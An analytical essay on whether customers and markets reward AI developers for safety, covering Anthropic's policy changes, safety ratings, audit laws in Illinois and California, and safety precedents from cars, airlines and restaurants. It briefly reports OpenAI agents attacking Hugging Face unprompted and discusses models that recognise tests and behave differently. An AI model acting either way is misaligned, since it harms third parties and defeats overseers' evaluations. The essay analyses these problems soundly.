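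Anthropic's argument is about public safety, not profit. But it would have less reason to fear falling behind if it expected customers to stay with a developer that paused, so the policy rewrite is fair evidence that it did not expect them to stay. The rewrite is weaker evidence that Anthropic's expectations had changed, because Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely under the old policy. They also report another argument for the rewrite, that a pause would have hurt Anthropic so much that it had an incentive not to admit a model had crossed a threshold.

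### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

Seven months after the rewrite, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says two things convinced him. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposes three steps:

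1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some forms of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests he expects a developer that slows down alone to lose some. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

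Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports the company's explanation that the call for a slower pace concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, not today's models. That is consistent with the essay, but it also means that Anthropic could support pacing without holding back the product it was about to sell.

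Holding back new models would cost Anthropic revenue because, according to the draft prospectus that Wang and Soni reviewed, new models drive customers' usage. The draft also says that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Anthropic's customers can also leave quickly. Dagens PS notes that many of the largest have no long-term contract and that two customers supplied almost a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue.

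In a close reading of the public filing, thezvi finds a sharper conflict. He says Anthropic's core business plan is for its models to take over building their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if they don't. Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asks for legal speed limits to prevent that process from running fully on its own. The two positions are compatible if the law restrains every developer, but a company that restrained only itself would give up what it says it needs to compete.

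In the same essay, Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He offers this as evidence of the company's sincerity, but it also supports the view that the market did not reward these choices, at least not immediately. He also argues that a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it is ahead, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. On this view, even a developer whose main aim is to spread caution has a reason to move fast.

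### How much caution a premium could pay for

Customers may still pay extra for caution. A trust premium could cover a short delay but fall far short of covering a pause, because the premium needed to offset a delay grows faster than the delay. In the earlier example of a model that sells for twelve months, a two-month delay required earning 20% more in each remaining month. A delay of m months requires m/(12−m) more, which is 9% for one month, 50% for four and 100% for six. No premium can offset a twelve-month delay, because no months remain in which to earn it.

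There is no obvious reason for the premium to grow at that rate. A bank might pay somewhat more for a model after two months of testing, but it is unlikely to pay double after six. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause until its safeguards were good enough, however long that took.

Anthropic's choices fit this pattern. It abandoned the commitment that could have kept it out of the market for months, but kept its existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, which it says it put in place "at reasonable costs". It also agreed to admit outside evaluators, although thezvi says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

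In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, which shows that a developer will sometimes accept a delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But OpenAI could keep selling its earlier models, so it gave up less than it would have by halting all new development.

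## The case that safety pays only when outsiders can check it

People who take the third position think caution pays only where outsiders can check it, because customers who would pay a careful developer more still have to work out which developer is careful.

### Why every reward for safety depends on information

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, explains the reasoning behind this position. It starts with three outside pressures that make companies in most industries invest in safety. Customers pay less for products they know to be dangerous, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators punish companies that break safety rules.

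All three work badly when the people applying the pressure cannot judge the product, a problem that regulators and courts share with customers. Regulators who cannot measure a system's risk may be too strict or too lenient. Courts often have to decide whether a company took reasonable care, which is hard without reliable records of what it did. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, gives lawsuits only a "subsidiary" role in governing frontier AI, behind administrative regulation. Under the reputation condition, a check that raises the yearly chance of catching a cheat from 5% to 50% cuts the profit needed to keep a developer honest by nine tenths.

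Even well-informed customers have little selfish reason to pay for strangers' protection, so officials, courts and insurers are the outsiders who most need to check work on catastrophic risks. Rivals need to check it too. Askell and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to take precautions if they trust one another to do the same and would lose little if that trust proved misplaced. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't all cut safety to get there. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers together hold every drug company to a minimum standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with theirs, makes a detailed proposal for rigorous outside assessment of the leading AI developers' safety and security practices.

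### Safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, test results and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies across six domains. Each expert graded the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains. The table shows the overall scores, out of 4.3, and the grades for three of the domains.

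| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
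| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Health inspectors can enter the restaurants they grade, but these reviewers had to rely mostly on what companies published. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It could not grade spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. It also had trouble telling whether a company was doing little or just disclosing little. Anthropic still leads without the information-sharing domain, which rewards openness. Its letter grades in the other five domains average about 2.4, against 2.0 for OpenAI and 1.8 for Google DeepMind, but those domains also draw on company documents.

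eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) tells its business readers that the grades raise questions about how AI suppliers govern themselves, but do not certify how safely any model performs. No customer appears to have said publicly that it chose a developer because of its grade. A bank would have trouble using the overall grade anyway, since user privacy is only one of the 37 indicators and most of the others concern matters that affect the bank no more than anyone else.

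### Government tests and embedded evaluators

Government institutes can examine the models themselves. Since 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In late 2024, they published joint results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1.

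Testers with access to a model can check its capabilities without relying on the developer's claims. However, testing a finished model reveals little about how well the developer guards it or whether managers ignored a warning before release. The institutes do not certify models as safe, and no commercial buyer appears to have made a purchase conditional on their findings.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, who could learn much more about the companies' conduct. With access like an employee's, they could find out whether staff skipped a test or changed a threshold after a model crossed it. Customers would learn only what the evaluators were free to publish, but the evaluators could at least tell the public whether they had received the promised access. That access is still incomplete, according to thezvi. The arrangement is also too new to expect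 evidence that it has won a contract.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require developers that train the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the act, including whether it has followed its own safety framework.

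The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so customers will be able to see whether the auditor found a serious breach.

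Customers will not necessarily learn from an audit whether the developer's rules were any good. A developer can pass more easily with an undemanding framework than with strict, precise rules, which give it more ways to fail. The Future of Life Institute found that even the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, and the audit gives companies a new reason to leave them out. Customers could judge the rules for themselves by reading the framework along with the audit, but few have the expertise.

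The fines are small for a large developer. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or $1 million about every 16 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. If the law makes a company of that size more careful, the published report, which customers, insurers and investors can read, is a more likely reason than the fines.

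California lets AI developers choose whether to hire an outside auditor. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the standards identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A careful developer can therefore use an audit in its defense, which is the sort of reward Askell and colleagues had in mind.

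A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not sell audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. The auditor must give its report to the audited company, so a customer may have to ask that company for a copy.

These laws depend on a profession of AI auditors that hardly exists yet. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois timetable leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the register "premature" because auditors have no objective standards to work to, and warned that questionable audits would create distrust. A supporter replied that registered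 auditors could do for AI what financial auditors do for company accounts. For now, that comparison supports the Chamber's objection, because accountants have detailed rules about what counts as revenue and nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

Buyers cannot yet use an audit required by Illinois or an auditor designated in California. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that many businesses already have outside firms audit their AI systems voluntarily. This suggests some demand for outside checks, but the article names no business that chose its AI developer because of an audit.

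### How checks can mislead

Even good auditors and raters depend on safety tests, which can fail to measure safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that across dozens of models, scores on many AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) rose closely with both general capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore build a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" score as safety progress without having done any safety work. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute still used safety benchmarks for part of its grade on current harms, though it describes them as a floor and also considers factors such as privacy and past incidents.

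Companies can also safety-wash with statements that no benchmark would contradict. The Future of Life Institute concluded that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. An Illinois act will make some of this illegal by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

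A harder problem, which Anthropic disclosed to investors as a limitation, is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain test and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. If a customer initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a pass should raise their confidence that it is safe to 83%. Now suppose dangerous models recognise half of all tests and behave perfectly in those. They then pass 60% of the time, and a pass should raise the customer's confidence only to about 63%. If they recognise every test, they always pass, and the customer's confidence should stay at 50%.

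Hiring an independent tester does not solve this, because the model may recognise the tester's questions too. Wang and Soni also report a warning in the prospectus that some unexpected capabilities may be discovered only after release, once they have caused serious incidents. An auditor can still check whether the developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. Such an audit can distinguish careful developers from careless ones, but it cannot show that a careful developer's model is safe.

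### The penalty on candour

Checks also depend on developers looking for their own failures and admitting to them. Suppose one developer investigates thoroughly and publishes ten safety failures, while another never looks and publishes none. A customer who compares only the number of failures would buy from the careless developer, though a well-informed one would be suspicious of its silence.

Anthropic says it faces penalties of this kind. It told investors about closer regulatory scrutiny and warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Risks filled about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of its draft prospectus, according to Wang and Soni, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns xAI. These figures don't show that Anthropic's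 models are more dangerous than xAI's, and the two companies are in different businesses, but a reader who simply counted warnings would get that impression.

Raters can offset the penalty for disclosure by giving lower scores to companies that stay silent. The Future of Life Institute gives credit for openness and lists OpenAI's regular reports on misuse of its models among the company's strengths. xAI, which did not return the institute's questionnaire this time, fell from fourth place to seventh, though reviewers had many other complaints about the company.

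Illinois keeps incident reports confidential. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and from 2029 the state will publish only anonymous totals and summaries. Developers therefore have less to fear from reporting honestly, but customers will not learn from the state which developers had the incidents and may blame careful and careless developers alike.

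### Are safety warnings advertising?

Some critics think talk of catastrophe is a sales technique, because a company that says its product might end humanity is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic warned of human extinction in its prospectus, yet the Los Angeles Times reported that the company was expected to raise about $100 billion at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

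Warnings about the future can also distract from harms that courts and regulators could hold a company responsible for today. The Los Angeles Times summarises another of its columns as arguing that apocalyptic fears about AI distract from these harms "just as its promoters hope". Chakravorti makes a related complaint about the prospectus, which covers catastrophic risk at length but mentions overreliance on AI only once and the loss of workers' skills not at all. On this account, a developer can look both responsible and powerful without giving anything up.

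The critics are right that a warning is poor evidence of care, because a careless developer can issue the same one. Their claim that warnings are good advertising is weaker. If it were true, more developers would presumably issue warnings, but the Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. Warnings also carry litigation risk. Perhaps they help only a company that already sells itself on safety, which would explain why some of Anthropic's rivals have not copied its warnings.

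Anthropic's defenders reply that outsiders should judge a developer by commitments that cost it something. A commitment separates careful developers from careless ones if a good reputation is worth more than the commitment costs a careful developer but less than it costs a careless one. Suppose a reputation for care is worth $20 million, and admitting outside evaluators costs any developer $5 million in staff time and security. A careless developer also expects to lose $50 million when the evaluators report what they find, so only a careful developer gains by admitting them.

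Few of the commitments made so far meet that test. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei cited Anthropic's early investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, as a sign of its commitment. But a careless developer could fund such research for about the same price. Anthropic's promise to pause could have cost far more, but only if the company had ever had to keep it, and it removed the promise first. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

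Giving evaluators access is harder to fake because a careless developer risks exposure as soon as they arrive. But refusing access would not prove that a developer was careless. A careful developer would also refuse if it feared that evaluators might leak its trade secrets and it estimated the total cost of admitting them at $25 million.

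## What car buyers, airline passengers and diners have paid for safety

Other industries have had decades to find out whether buyers pay for safety, and economists have measured the result in several. The closest precedent for Anthropic's strategy is a car manufacturer that built its whole brand on safety.

### Volvo

In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at the Swedish carmaker Volvo, designed a seat belt that crosses the chest and hips and fastens at three points. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, few manufacturers fitted belts at the time, and those belts crossed only the chest or the hips and were neither very safe nor comfortable. Volvo made the new belt standard in the front seats of two models that year. The company was unsure it would get a patent, because another three-point belt already existed.

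Volvo patented the three-point seat belt and let other carmakers use it for free. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* repeats an estimate that the belt has saved at least a million people. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, a press release for the belt's fiftieth anniversary, puts the number at "many hundreds of thousands". Both companies benefit from a large figure, but nobody seriously doubts that the belt works.

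Volvo gave up licence fees and exclusive use of the seat belt when it opened the patent, but it gained a story it still uses in its publicity. Rivals adopted the belt, as the race to the top would predict, but they could copy it for free, and American rules required belts in new cars from 1968. Their adoption is therefore weak evidence that Volvo was taking their customers.

It is hard to say how much Volvo's reputation for safety has earned it. Ford paid $6.45 billion for Volvo's car business in 1999 and agreed in 2010 to sell it to the Chinese company Geely for $1.8 billion. When Volvo Cars listed its shares in 2021, investors valued it at about $18 billion. Its reputation for safety cannot have changed nearly as much as its price. Ford sold soon after a financial crisis, when it wanted cash and car companies were cheap, and Volvo brought out a new range of models under Geely. Volvo has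 also stayed fairly small, selling about 763,000 cars in 2024, while BMW sold about 2.2 million under its main brand. A reputation for safety may help a carmaker charge premium prices, but most people who buy expensive cars still choose other brands.

Crash tests later made it easier for rivals to show that their cars were safe too. Euro NCAP, a European testing programme, published its first ratings in 1997. Ratings help the safest manufacturer at first, because buyers no longer have to rely on its own claims. Rivals then design their cars to do well in the same test, and once they all have five stars, the manufacturer can no longer use its rating to set itself apart.

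### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

Car executives used to say that safety doesn't sell, and their favourite evidence was Ford's 1956 range. The Henry Ford museum still repeats this account in its note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* (1955). Ronan (1979) disputes this account in *Seat Belts*, a history for the US Department of Transportation.

Ford gave every 1956 car stronger door latches, a steering wheel that absorbed some of the force of a crash, and a mirror less likely to shatter. It supplied seat belts and padding at cost as optional extras. Ford also raised its advertising budget by 30%, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it for safety. Chevrolet, its main competitor, had a restyled car and advertised horsepower. When Chevrolet pulled ahead that winter, Ford's managers ordered the safety theme played down, and by late summer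 it had disappeared from the advertisements.

Ronan finds that customers liked the safety features. Among buyers of 1956 Fords, 45% ordered the padding and about one in seven ordered belts. By comparison, 25% had ordered automatic transmission in its first year and 4% had ordered power steering. Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers who were used to making about 50 a month, and it ran short. Its sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold an extra 200,000 cars.

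This is good evidence against the claim that the campaign hurt sales, but weaker evidence that safety made Ford money. Six out of seven buyers turned down seat belts that Ford was selling at cost, and only 14% of buyers named safety as their main reason for choosing a Ford. Ford's market share rose further, to 30.4% in 1957, after the company went back to advertising style and performance.

Ford's campaign changed what competitors sold. General Motors had planned not to offer seat belts, but it began offering them as an option by late 1955, within months of Ford's first advertisements. Ronan also reports a claim by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader that General Motors executives pressed Ford to stop the campaign because talk of collisions put people off driving.

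Buyers at the time were poor judges of seat belts. Many believed they would be safer if a crash threw them clear of the car, although researchers at Cornell University had found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of serious injury. Buyers also could not tell good belts from bad ones in a shop, a problem like the one Akerlof described in the market for used cars. When the product-testing organisation Consumers Union examined 39 brands in early 1956, two-thirds failed minimum standards, including some that carmakers sold as optional equipment.

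### Air bags

General Motors sold air bags between 1974 and 1976, for $235 to $315 on some of its larger cars. It had planned to make 150,000 cars with them but sold just over 10,000. Customers may not have wanted them, but many dealers also knew little about them, and some talked interested buyers out of ordering one. No American carmaker was selling air bags by the end of the decade.

Air bags returned in the 1980s with the help of a regulation that required every new car sold in the United States to have either an air bag or a self-fastening belt by the 1990 model year. Buyers preferred air bags almost at once, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Carmakers sold more than a million cars with driver's air bags in 1990, and by 1993 most new cars had one. Mercedes-Benz, the only carmaker offering them in 1984, therefore kept its advantage for less than ten years.

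*Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) argues that carmakers fitted air bags because customers were willing to pay for them, and that customers became willing to pay more as they heard from the media and friends how air bags had performed in real crashes. It estimates that the average buyer would pay $331 for a driver's air bag in 1991 and just over $500 by 1993. In a survey described in Quirk's *Air bags are accepted despite lingering questions*, 44% of American adults said they would pay $500 more for a car with an air bag, up from 29% in 1990. General Motors paid for part of that survey, and people often say they would pay more than they really do.

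Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, compared the prices people paid for used cars of the same model made just before and just after the manufacturer added air bags, so the air bag was the main difference. In 1991 a driver's air bag raised a car's price by $2,000 to $8,000, in 2010 dollars. The premium then fell by $300 to $1,100 a year and was below zero by the early 2000s. The researchers call their estimates imprecise and suspect that some buyers distrusted air bags after reports in 1996 and 1997 of the danger to small children and short drivers.

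Even the lowest of those 1991 figures is several times what Mannering and Winston found. The most likely reason is that the studies covered different buyers. When few cars had air bags, the buyers most worried about crashes competed for them and set the price. As air bags became common, sellers also had to find buyers who cared less, and the price fell towards what those buyers would pay. The premium could shrink even if nobody changed their mind about safety. An AI developer that earns a premium from a few very cautious customers could lose it in the same way once several careful developers compete for everyone else.

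A rough calculation shows why buyers might pay so much. Rohlfs and colleagues estimate that a driver's air bag prevents about 20 deaths a year for every million cars in use. For a buyer who values avoiding one expected death at $10 million, which is within the study's range for the median buyer, that protection should be worth $200 a year. Ignoring interest, that comes to $2,000 over ten years, all of it from the buyer's own safety.

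Regulation played a larger part in the spread of air bags than Mannering and Winston suggested. They took that spread as a sign that the market had worked and that safety regulation might be unnecessary. But as Rohlfs and colleagues point out, Chrysler said regulation was the main reason it decided in 1988 to put air bags in all its cars, while Ford and General Motors lagged behind and said customers would not cover the cost. Congress then required air bags in all new cars by the 1997 model year. Demand probably led carmakers to meet the earlier rule with air bags instead of automatic belts, but even the cheapest cars got air bags because of the rules.

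No such rule covered anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. General Motors fitted them to between 80% and 90% of its cars from 1994 to 2001. It had once used them to distinguish itself from Ford and Chrysler, but it dropped them as standard equipment on most of its 2003 models to save about $160 a car.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire air bags and anti-lock brakes, but that the equipment had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers used the extra protection to drive faster. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in deaths that Rohlfs and colleagues found, though a device could prevent deaths without preventing many injuries. If some drivers did speed up, other people on the road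 gained nothing from those drivers' safety equipment. A company that trusts an AI model's safeguards might likewise give the model more freedom and lose some of the safety benefit.

### Airlines after crashes

Flying makes customers think about safety more than most products do, but the transport economist Ian Savage observes that airlines rarely compete on it openly. In his account, economic theory predicts that profit-seeking airlines would offer different levels of safety, as they do with comfort, but market failures interfere.

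Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, estimated how many people would have flown with an airline if it had not had a crash, and compared that with how many did. Crashes had little or no effect on demand before the United States deregulated air travel in 1978. Afterwards there were weak signs of an effect, equal to a temporary loss of about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average-sized jet airline.

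The study also looked at share prices, which reflect how much future profit investors expect an airline to lose after an accident. An airline's value fell by an average of $4.5 million. If a crash killed 100 people and each death counted as a loss of $1 million, far less than the values in the air-bag study, the airline's owners would bear less than 5% of the harm. Insurance covers most of the direct costs of an accident, so the main risk to owners is losing customers, and the airlines did not lose many.

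Investors seem to distinguish between accidents that were the airline's fault and those that were not. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found a significant loss in share value only after accidents that were the airline's fault. Reputation can reward care only if outsiders make that distinction. Scheraga and Ornstein, however, in *Market forces and airline safety*, attributed large movements in share prices after accidents to investors treating airline shares as short-term bets. They concluded that the losses give managers no direct reason to improve safety.

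Some airlines have suffered much more than the average after a crash. Brookings' *Airlines are safer than ever* blames market pressure for Air Florida going out of business after one of its planes crashed into the Potomac River, and for ValuJet's decision to become AirTran after a crash in the Everglades. Both examples are weaker than they seem, because Air Florida was already short of money when its plane crashed, and the government grounded ValuJet for several months, so passengers could not have kept flying with it. Small or new airlines may still have more to fear from a crash than large ones, because passengers have less of a record to weigh against it.

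### Recalls, restaurant grades and software flaws

Product recalls are far more common than air crashes, so they provide more data. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) examined share prices around drug and car recalls. They found that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of repairing or destroying the products, and that competitors' shares also fell. These losses seemed to show that a recall destroys a company's valuable reputation and damages its industry's.

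Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reanalyzed the same car recalls after correcting problems in the data and, contrary to the earlier result, found little evidence that share prices fell significantly for either the company or its competitors. Car recalls may be too ordinary to change anyone's opinion of the manufacturer. A recall also shows that the company or a regulator found the fault and that someone is fixing it, which may reassure as many buyers as it alarms.

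Restaurants provide the best evidence of what a public check can do. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring them to display their hygiene inspection grade in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants before, but diners could not easily see the results. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared restaurants before and after the change. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores also improved.

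The study also reported that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that this was probably a mistake. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across southern California just before the grades appeared, and admissions fell by a similar amount in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Their criticism does not affect the finding about revenue. Together, the studies suggest that diners will reward a good grade whether or not it makes them healthier. Scores in Los Angeles also bunched just above the 90 points needed for an A, a sign that some inspectors were generous to restaurants near the cutoff.

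Software companies, unlike restaurants, often choose between releasing now and looking longer for faults. Telang and Wattal (2007) found in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* that a software company's shares fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a security flaw in its product. The loss was larger for severe flaws, for smaller companies, in more competitive markets and when the company had no fix ready.

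A 0.6% fall in the value of a $10 billion company costs its owners $60 million, which would pay for a lot of testing. But if avoiding the flaw meant releasing the product a month late and losing $100 million in profit, the company would do better to release it and repair it afterwards. The loss is larger when no fix is ready, which also supports this strategy because companies benefit from repairing faults quickly as well as from preventing them.

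### Which of these markets resembles AI

The table compares these markets with the two kinds of AI safety.

| Market | Who is protected | How often failures come to light | Outside checks | Does safety delay the product? | How soon rivals catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Mainly the buyer | Often, across all cars | Crash ratings and legal minimums | Usually little | Under ten years for air bags |
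| Airlines | Mainly the passengers | Very rarely | Inspections and crash investigations | Sometimes, when planes need checks | Legal minimums keep airlines close |
| Restaurants | The diners | Often, but the cause is hard to trace | Grades in the window | No | Within months |
| Business software | Mainly the customer | Often | Public reports of flaws | Yes, if the maker tests for longer | Often with the next version |
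| AI, product safety | Mainly the customer | Often | Some tests and audits | Yes, but makers can fix many faults later | Often with the next model |
| AI, catastrophic-risk safety | Mainly strangers | Almost never | Some tests, few audits | Yes, sometimes by months | Quickly on paper, slowly where it costs sales |

In product safety, AI most resembles business software. The buyers are often the same companies, they discover faults as they use the product, and the maker can repair many of them after release. The software evidence predicts a real but modest penalty for failure, and a reward for fixing problems fast that may be as large as the reward for waiting to release. Restaurant grades suggest that the reward for safety would grow if buyers had a simple rating they trusted. However, a kitchen is much easier to grade than an AI model, and restaurant grades measure a risk to the diners themselves.

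Cars are a less useful guide to how buyers respond to delay. A buyer who wanted an air bag paid more for it but seldom had to wait months for a car. The air-bag studies therefore show that people will pay for their own protection, but not whether they would accept an older or slower product to get it.

The catalytic converter is the most telling comparison for catastrophic-risk safety, because it cleans exhaust fumes and nearly all of the benefit goes to people outside the car. Converters cost about $250 when American carmakers began fitting them in 1975, roughly what General Motors was charging for air bags. Emissions law all but required them, and by the end of the decade virtually every new car in the country had one.

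Drivers do not seem to have valued emissions controls much. Dunham, an economist who studied used-car prices, found that when new cars gained safety equipment, older cars without it lost value, as expected if buyers want the equipment. New emissions controls did not lower the value of older cars, although between 1972 and 1991 emissions rules added about $1,400 to the cost of making a car and safety rules only $900. Early emissions controls also made some cars run worse, which could hide a small willingness to pay for clean air. Still, this is the only one of these cases in which buyers chose between protecting themselves and protecting strangers at similar prices, and they paid to protect themselves.

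Airline safety also resembles catastrophic-risk safety in that accidents are rare. Market pressure should work better on airlines than on AI developers, because the people at risk buy the tickets. Even so, the average crash cost an airline's owners a small fraction of the harm it caused. An AI catastrophe could cost the developer responsible far more, perhaps its whole business, but customers would have given it little reason to prepare during the many years without an accident beforehand.

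## Whether AI customers choose developers for their caution

Car buyers were much more willing to pay for their own safety than for cleaner air. AI customers seem to have similar priorities, judging by their poll answers, their purchases and their reactions to four events in 2026 that could have changed their opinion of a developer.

### What buyers say they want

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 American managers in July 2026 for *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), asking how important various factors were when they decided whether to keep or change AI platforms. Among the 500 managers at companies with 5,000 or more employees, 78% called accurate, high-quality output very important. Security, privacy and data handling came next at 75%, then legal, risk and compliance requirements at 73%. Total cost ranked eighth of twelve factors, at 52%. Among companies of this size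 that had changed their AI setup in the past year, 49% gave better quality as a major reason, 48% gave security or data governance, and 22% gave lower cost. Morning Consult names no outside sponsor, and it uses the results to advertise its survey panels.

The leading factors all protect the customer, so the survey is evidence about product safety only.

Managers may also overstate their concern for security and understate their concern for cost, since few people like to admit to cutting corners. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), some businesses responded to AI bills that summer by setting company-wide defaults that steered staff away from the most advanced models. Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, so it can see what its customers spend. For *Enterprise AI for SMBs*, a comparison of eight AI brands, Morning Consult asked buyers what had stopped them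 adopting a particular tool. About 27% named a large upfront commitment and about as many named confusing prices, but only 8.5% named a supplier that could not pass a security review. Most well-known suppliers presumably pass, so the low figure does not mean buyers would accept one that failed.

Pink, in *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage*, reports Anthropic's scores from the same brand research. The scores measure how much more or less often buyers link a brand with a need than its general prominence would predict. Anthropic scored +6 among IT managers for "governed innovation" and +6 among business managers for "audit-ready governance", where Google and OpenAI both scored below zero. On "trustworthy AI", the need that brings most buyers to the market, it scored only +1 and −1 with the two groups. It did worst on delivering measurable value, at −5 and −7. Pink works for Morning Consult,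 which sells such research to companies, and gives neither a date nor a sample size. If the scores are right, Anthropic has a reputation for being well run, but buyers don't find it much more trustworthy than its rivals.

Some customers say they chose Anthropic for its caution. An engineering director at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, told VentureBeat that Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more than other LLMs". The company had another reason to be pleased with Claude, which helped it build new features 20% to 30% faster.

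VentureBeat argues that businesses prefer Claude because safety work makes it more predictable. Its evidence is a December 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models and OpenAI had 27%. The article does not mention that Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic. Even if the estimate is accurate, market share cannot show why customers chose a supplier. In the same data, Anthropic's lead was much larger in coding, at 54% to 21%, which suggests that software developers accounted for much of its overall lead.

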